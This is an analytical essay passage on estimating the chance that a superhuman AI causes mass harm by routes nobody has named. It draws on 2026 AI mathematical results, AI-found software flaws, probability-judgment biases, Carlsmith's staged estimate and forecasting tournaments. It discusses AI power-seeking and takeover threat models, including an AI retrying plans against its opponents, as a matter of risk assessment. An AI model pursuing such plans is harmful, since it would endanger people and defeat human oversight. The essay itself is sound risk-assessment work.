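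AI systems may share a way of searching that people lack. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system that worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it found the same central idea as the first AI, which people had missed for 80 years. This suggests that the first AI's success was not a fluke, but it does not show how often the second system would succeed on an open problem, because its developers chose a problem whose answer they already knew.

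The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, supports Wood. It says that if a map built from polynomials meets a simple condition, another such map can undo it. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three variables. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, set out to understand how someone could have found it without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) uses elementary mathematics. It starts from a simple polynomial, makes the simplest choice at each step and reaches essentially the same map. But van den Essen chose that starting point after seeing the AI's answer, and he admits he had first assumed that one like it was too much to hope for. The two-variable case is still open. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author spent a month discussing that case with chatbots, reports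 that nobody "of either species" has settled it.

Experts on the invariant subspace problem had been trying to prove the wrong answer. The problem asks whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew it after a gap came to light within days. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped show that the answer is no for a broader class of spaces, posted a paper arguing that it is yes for this one. Claude then proved in five pages that the answer is no, by constructing a transformation that maps no such part into itself.

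Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results on November 5 and finished the proof nine days later. That construction was one of the proof's main ingredients, and people had had only about a month to use it. In any failed search, q describes what the searchers could have found with the ideas available at the time, so a search for plans from 2025 is weaker evidence of what an AI could find after a year of new discoveries.

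### Old ideas in new places

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, written before the October results, says AI's progress on open problems had so far come from existing ideas and techniques, often applied in unexpected ways. Some of the October results fit this description. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

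If AI only recombines what people know, a dangerous plan would need known ingredients, which rules out some of the more exotic scenarios. This is only limited reassurance, because a thousand known techniques can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and people have tried very few of them. A team that considers each technique separately could cover single techniques very well and still miss almost all the combinations.

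Software gives evidence similar to that from mathematics. Programmers have inspected cURL, which transfers data between computers, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, for more than 25 years. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that people disclosed more flaws in both programs in 2026, and that most of the additional flaws are marked as found with AI's help. So the earlier inspections had missed many flaws. In Firefox and Microsoft's products, AI is credited with only a small part of the increase. In general, the number of severe flaws is rising more slowly than the number of minor ones. People may have already found a larger share of the severe flaws because they looked hardest for those, or severe flaws may be harder for AI to find. If the first explanation is right, coverage may be higher for the plans that matter most.

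The same page shows that the number of flaws attackers are known to have exploited has so far grown much more slowly than the number of known flaws. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

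This finding is evidence against the idea that a capable AI immediately produces attacks nobody could have imagined, but it has three weaknesses. The agency can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. Criminals have little reason to look for new methods while old ones still work, so the absence of new methods may reflect what attackers need more than what AI could find. And many of the attackers used cheap open models, which are some months behind the best ones. The finding is therefore better evidence of what ordinary criminals do with AI than of what a superhuman AI could do. But if better models became common and attacks remained familiar for several years, an assessor should become more doubtful about unnamed routes in this field.

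### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

A mathematician or a computer can check a proof as soon as it exists. Many of the 2026 results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the previous ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt Claude's proof and ran it through three separate checking programs within four days of its publication. An AI can use the same tools while it works, so it can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and show people only the success.

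Few plans in the world can be retried freely after a failure. An AI with a 1% chance of success at each attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. If the first failure alerts its opponents and ends the contest, its chance is still 1%. Wood notes that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times an AI claimed a proof and was wrong. Those errors do little harm in mathematics, but an AI that acted on an equally mistaken plan could alert its opponents.

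Mathematicians also care whether something exists, even when it is far too small to be of practical use. The short version of the unit distance proof shows that n points can have at least n^(1 + ε) pairs at distance one, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This refutes Erdős's conjecture, but n would need more than 10³⁶ digits for the extra factor n^ε to reach 2. A plan to cause mass death needs a large effect on a real population, not merely a positive one. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that some of the ideas behind them would lead to practical applications if people came to understand them.

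Performance on open-ended work is probably a better guide to how well AI could act in the world, and AI looks weaker at that kind of work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. A model that behaves like this would be a poor strategist, even if it could prove many theorems. But the range of work AI does well has grown quickly. In May, Gowers expected that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had seemed, and five months later it had done so.

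The gap between mathematics and action is narrower in some fields than in others. Finding software flaws resembles proving theorems because an attacker can practise on a private copy, as the program that beat KataGo did, but nobody can practise on a copy of a government. Unlike a proof, which fails if one step is wrong, a plan can survive several mistakes if its author can correct them in time, so mathematics is more demanding in that respect.

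An assessor should therefore estimate q separately for different parts of a plan. AI's record is a good reason to give less weight to experts' failure to find a way into a program they have inspected. The mathematical results are a much weaker reason to discount the judgement of diplomats and soldiers who cannot think of a way for an AI to win over an army.

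## Putting a probability on plans nobody has described

A failed search for plans still leaves some chance that a workable one exists, so an estimate of the total danger has to include plans that nobody has described. Take the AI in the template and assume that it tries to cause the harm. Let N be the chance that at least one named route works, and let r be the chance that an unnamed route works if no named one does. Then

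P(some route works) = N + (1 − N) × r

The second part, (1 − N) × r, is the catch-all, the probability an assessor reserves for possibilities nobody has described. Suppose experts have studied the named routes and agree that N is 5%.

| r | Total if N is 5% | Total if N is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 30% |

The experts agree about every route on their list, but the total could be 6% or about 34%, depending on r, the probability given to routes not on the list. If r is 30%, proving that none of the listed routes could work would lower the total only from 33.5% to 30%, unless the proof also gave a reason to lower r.

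These figures apply only if the AI makes an attempt. If there is a 10% chance that it tries, 6% becomes 0.6% and 33.5% becomes about 3.4%. Most public estimates already include the chance of an attempt, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

### The hypothesis "none of the above"

In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the "catch-all hypothesis" that every seriously proposed theory is false. An example in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) helps show why it is so hard to give this hypothesis a probability. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the legal precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive.

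A careful kitchen has a 0.01⁵ chance of five positives, or one in ten billion, and a careless one has a 0.2⁵ chance, or about one in 3,000. Carelessness explains the results far better, but still poorly. The inspector now thinks of a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated.

Suppose she had reserved 1% for "something else" before the tests and divided the rest equally between the two kitchens. If "something else" made five positives certain, its probability would now be 98%. If it gave them only a one in 10,000 chance, its probability would fall to about 0.6%. She can't tell which figure is right, because she can't work out how likely "something else" made five positives until somebody says what it is. Similarly, an assessor can't tell how far a year without an AI disaster should lower r without knowing how likely such a year was if an unnamed route could work.

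According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no number. In an exchange that *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces, the statistician Dennis Lindley instead gives it a probability of ε, a letter mathematicians normally use for very small quantities. George Barnard answers that ε could be anything up to 1 and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". The phrase "residual risk" similarly makes the unnamed routes sound unimportant before anyone has estimated their probability.

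In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make sense of a catch-all that covers every possibility they haven't thought of. To define it, the person would have to subtract the known possibilities from a complete set, which nobody has. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls against the charge that they are defective. Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest kind, which covers only a broad class of events that someone suspects they have left out. For example, someone deciding whether to cycle to work can give a probability to "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies.

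The modest kind is enough for assessing AI. The template fixes the harm and the AI's means, so "the AI causes this harm by a route that is not on our list" is a definite event, and people could later check whether it had happened. The assessor has to draw the boundary between N and r carefully. A new way of breaking into computers is an undescribed plan, but it belongs to a named route, so N has to include it. If N covers only the plans people have written down, and r covers only new routes, then neither includes the undescribed plans that use named routes.

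A decision can depend on r even if nobody gives it a number. Steele and Stefánsson use the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour it based on every outcome she can name, but still reject it because of outcomes she may have missed. Her decision shows that she thinks the unnamed outcomes are likely enough, and bad enough, to outweigh the named ones. Similarly, a company that releases an AI after checking only the named routes has acted as if r were small.

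Steele and Stefánsson also say that people should expect to have missed something when a situation is new or complicated. Past surprises are a guide to both. A contest with a superhuman AI would be new and complicated, which is a good reason not to set r near zero but doesn't determine whether it should be 3% or 30%.

Shimony argues in *Vindication* that people who favour seriously proposed hypotheses over ones nobody has suggested may learn a great deal, while people who let unspecified doubts undermine every test will learn nothing. This is good advice for a scientist, who can correct a mistake later. It is less reassuring if the mistake would kill a tenth of humanity, but an assessor who lets vague doubts push r towards 100% will also learn nothing from any evidence.

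### When someone names a new route

The philosopher John Earman described the catch-all as a well from which new theories draw their initial probability, as Wenmackers and Romeijn report. If N is 5% and r is 10%, the total is 14.5%. Suppose someone now describes a new route that raises N to 7%. If the description only gives a name to part of what the assessor had already allowed for, the total should stay at 14.5%, and r should fall to

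(0.145 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07) ≈ 0.081

An assessor who leaves r at 10% will get a total of 16.3%, and the danger will seem to grow every time somebody publishes a scenario.

Earman was dissatisfied with this picture, partly because it gives each later theory a smaller share. There may also be more undiscovered routes than anyone thought. If people keep finding workable routes that were not on the list, this is evidence that the list is poor, and r should stay the same or even rise. If they search hard and find only variations on old ideas, r should fall, though not by much if a superhuman AI would search differently.

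### How people misjudge the parts

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, describes an experiment in which people saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

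Students who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" an average of 7.8% and gave the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism a total of 39%. Other students saw a tree without those three branches. They should have put the missing 39% under "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%, but they gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but still increased the category by only about half as much as they should have.

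*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The second explanation would make the mistake look worse than it is, since someone could reasonably count a faulty starter as a battery problem. The first is the most worrying for someone assessing AI, because the students had at least heard of ignition systems, while the assessor has to allow for routes that nobody has thought of.

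The experiment is therefore a reason to suspect that people set r too low. We can't use it to calculate how much to raise r, because the participants knew that the car had failed and only had to divide the probability among possible causes. Someone estimating r doesn't know whether the disaster would happen at all.

Another error makes the named routes look too likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda, who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist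 movement" for another group, and 57% still rated the more detailed description as more likely.

Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a conference in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. A second group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, gave an average of 0.47%. The invasion made the story easier to believe, but adding a condition cannot make an event more likely.

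The detailed plan that critics demand from people who fear AI would therefore probably persuade those critics too easily. Tversky and Kahneman warned that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, they favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. The catch-all, which covers every plan nobody has described, can happen in many unlikely ways, so people who rely on scenarios will tend to underrate it.

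Asking for counts instead of percentages makes people less likely to rate part of a group as larger than the whole. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. An assessor could ask experts to imagine 100 worlds that fit the template and say in how many the AI succeeds, and in how many of those it uses a route on the list.

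### What happens when people list the parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that an event seems more likely when its parts are listed. They asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group gave natural causes a probability of 58%. Another judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%.

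The list brought the students closer to the truth in one case and further from it in the other, because about 92% of deaths were natural and 8% were not. Breaking a question into parts raises the estimate whether it was too low or too high, so it doesn't by itself make estimates more accurate.

People also give a catch-all category a higher probability when they can list what it contains. In a study of 32 men with experience planning searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways a lost person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. Nobody can list routes that no one has described, so a long list of named routes will tend to lower the probability people give to unnamed ones. Listing can also lower the estimate of the danger as a whole, since Tversky and Koehler found that people judge an outcome less likely when the alternative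 to it is broken into parts. A report with ten pages on safeguards and one on attacks will probably make the danger look smaller than a report with ten pages on attacks and one on safeguards.

| Experiment | Error | Likely effect on an assessment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | People give too little to "all other problems" | r is too low |
| Conjunction | A detailed story seems likelier than a broader event | N is too high |
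| Listing parts | An event seems likelier when people see its parts | N is too high after a list of routes, and the total is too low after a list of safeguards |

Nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel out. But if r is large, an error in r matters much more than an error in a 5% estimate for the named routes.

### Multiplying the stages

One way to estimate the total probability is to break the path to disaster into stages, estimate how likely each stage is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

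| Stage | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
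| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

None of the stages specifies a weapon or a technique, so the 40% in the fifth stage covers named and unnamed routes together. Carlsmith therefore didn't have to list the routes, but readers can't separate his estimate of r from the rest of the 40%. The product also leaves out disasters that skip a stage, such as one in which a person uses an obedient AI to seize power.

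Small changes compound over six stages. Raising every estimate by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, would make the overall probability about 13%, while lowering every estimate by ten points would make it 1.6%. Carlsmith later raised his overall probability to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky has criticised this method in general as the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage about a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance under 2%, and Trump won. Yudkowsky says three mistakes make such estimates too low. When people estimate a later stage, they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. They also hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they overlook paths that avoid some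 of the stages.

The first mistake is easy to make in Carlsmith's fifth stage. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, they are probably more capable than anyone expected, or people are less prepared. That should raise the probability that the systems go on to win. But the disaster would also alert everyone to the danger, which should lower that probability.

These are mistakes in choosing the numbers, and the multiplication is sound. Splitting a scenario into stages also protects against the error in the Linda experiment, because it makes people notice how many things must happen for a persuasive story to come true. Silver's failure is only one case, and an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens.

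A useful check is to list the stages that the opposite outcome would require. Suppose safety requires five things, such as developers finding a method that works and all of them using it, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of safety is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves about a 67% chance of disaster. This calculation contradicts Carlsmith's, so anyone who accepts both needs to find which stages are unnecessary or which numbers are wrong.

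### Comparing AI with past cases

Another way is to start from how often similar things have happened. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes, which are groups of cases to which superhuman AI might belong. Depending on how one chooses and combines them, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control ranges from 5% to 60%.

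| Reference class | What it measures | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| New species far more intelligent than the rest | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The first figure is more than a thousand times the last, so the estimate depends mostly on what we decide AI resembles. People who worry about AI often compare it to humans, the main example of a new and much more intelligent species. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that asteroids are a poor comparison for an opponent that adapts its plans.

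The figure for inventions shows how much depends on counting. No invention has caused human extinction, but that doesn't prove the chance is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that, after n inventions and no extinctions, gives the next one a chance of

0.5 / (n + 1)

With 81 inventions, the estimate is 0.61%, the lowest for this class. With only seven, it is 6.25%, close to the highest. Counting broad categories of inventions instead of individual ones therefore gives an estimate about ten times as high from the same history. The history itself is also a problem, since nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

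Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a person needs to reach a very high or very low number. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) considers AI an extreme case of the problem because it has no close reference class. Both are right, since the figures make an estimate of one in a billion hard to defend but don't show whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%.

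One clear advantage of reference classes over stages is that they automatically include unnamed routes. The large animals that died out after humans arrived count in the total even though they could not have described a spear. Because the classes count all routes together, they provide only a total and no separate value for r. To estimate r, an assessor would need a different class, made up of old lists of threats, and would check how often the harm that eventually came was missing from the list.

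### Asking forecasters

A forecasting tournament collects estimates from many people, who exchange arguments and revise their numbers. Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a large one in 2022 on threats to humanity, with 89 superforecasters, 32 AI experts and 48 experts on other threats. Mandel reports the participants' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that threat |
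|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Each group thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, although the experts' figures were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Disagreement was also wider about AI than about any other threat, and the AI experts disagreed with one another more than members of the other groups did. The medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel are not directly comparable because they concern the deaths of a tenth of humanity, not extinction.

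Much of the forecasters' written reasoning concerned routes nobody had named. Those with low estimates argued that it would be hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places, and expected humanity to respond in time. Those with high estimates stressed that a superhuman AI could have goals that conflict with ours and find means that people had not foreseen. The first group was mainly judging the routes it could picture, while the second gave more weight to routes nobody had described.

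In the institute's later project, sceptics and worried experts spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, but their estimates for this century hardly moved. They expected similar things to happen by 2030, so few near-term events would settle their dispute. They disagreed much less about the next 1,000 years. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction or a drastic fall in human wellbeing in that time was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. So a large part of their disagreement was about how fast things would change and how well people would adapt.

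Superforecasters' good record on other questions is a reason to trust them, but their record on AI is weaker. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. This matters because low estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 often rely on slow AI progress, though forecasters who underestimate that progress may not underestimate what a very capable AI could do to people.

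Forecasts can also move quickly for unclear reasons. Mandel found that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, moved from July 2050 to August 2038 in less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The shift may have come partly from learning and partly from seeing AI in the news every day. Mandel also notes that experts and the public both see AI as a serious threat, but that the basis for their agreement "remains obscure".

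Tournament organisers could learn more by asking forecasters for N and r separately. At present, two forecasters may both answer 3% for opposite reasons. One may fear a known route and think the list of routes is complete, while the other dismisses every known route but suspects the list is incomplete.

### Reporting a range for r

None of the three methods produces a precise value for r, so an assessor should report a range and justify both ends. It helps to split r into the probability that a workable unnamed plan exists, given what earlier searches have failed to find, and the probability that the AI would find such a plan and carry it out.

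Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor puts the first probability between 10% and 41%. The lower end is 10% because lists of threats have often missed something important. The upper end comes from starting at 50% and updating after a search with 30% coverage fails. The assessor puts the second probability between 10% and 50%, depending on how much the AI would have to learn from slow experiments. Then r is between 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and 0.41 × 0.5 ≈ 21%. If N is 5%, the total is between 6% and 24%.

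A requirement shared by all the plans can lower the upper end of the range. In the example of the ten routes that all depended on the AI's escape, that requirement limited the total to 30%. With the same limit and N at 5%, r can't exceed (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 26%. That doesn't change the range here, but a requirement with only a 15% chance of being met would limit r to about 11%.

A single estimate should use the average value of r, weighted by how likely each value is, because the most likely value can be misleading. If the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that r is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 21%, the average is 3%. The total is then nearly 8%, instead of the 6% that the most likely value would give.

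Often a decision doesn't require a precise number. Suppose a regulator will accept a total of at most 10% for an AI that tries to cause the harm. With N at 5%, the regulator only has to decide whether r is above or below

(0.10 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 5.3%

Whether r is above or below 5.3% is much easier to argue about than its exact size, and people can say in advance what would change their answer. They would have reason to put r above 5.3% if teams did poorly when tested on past surprises, and below it if there were a well-supported limit that also covered unnamed routes.
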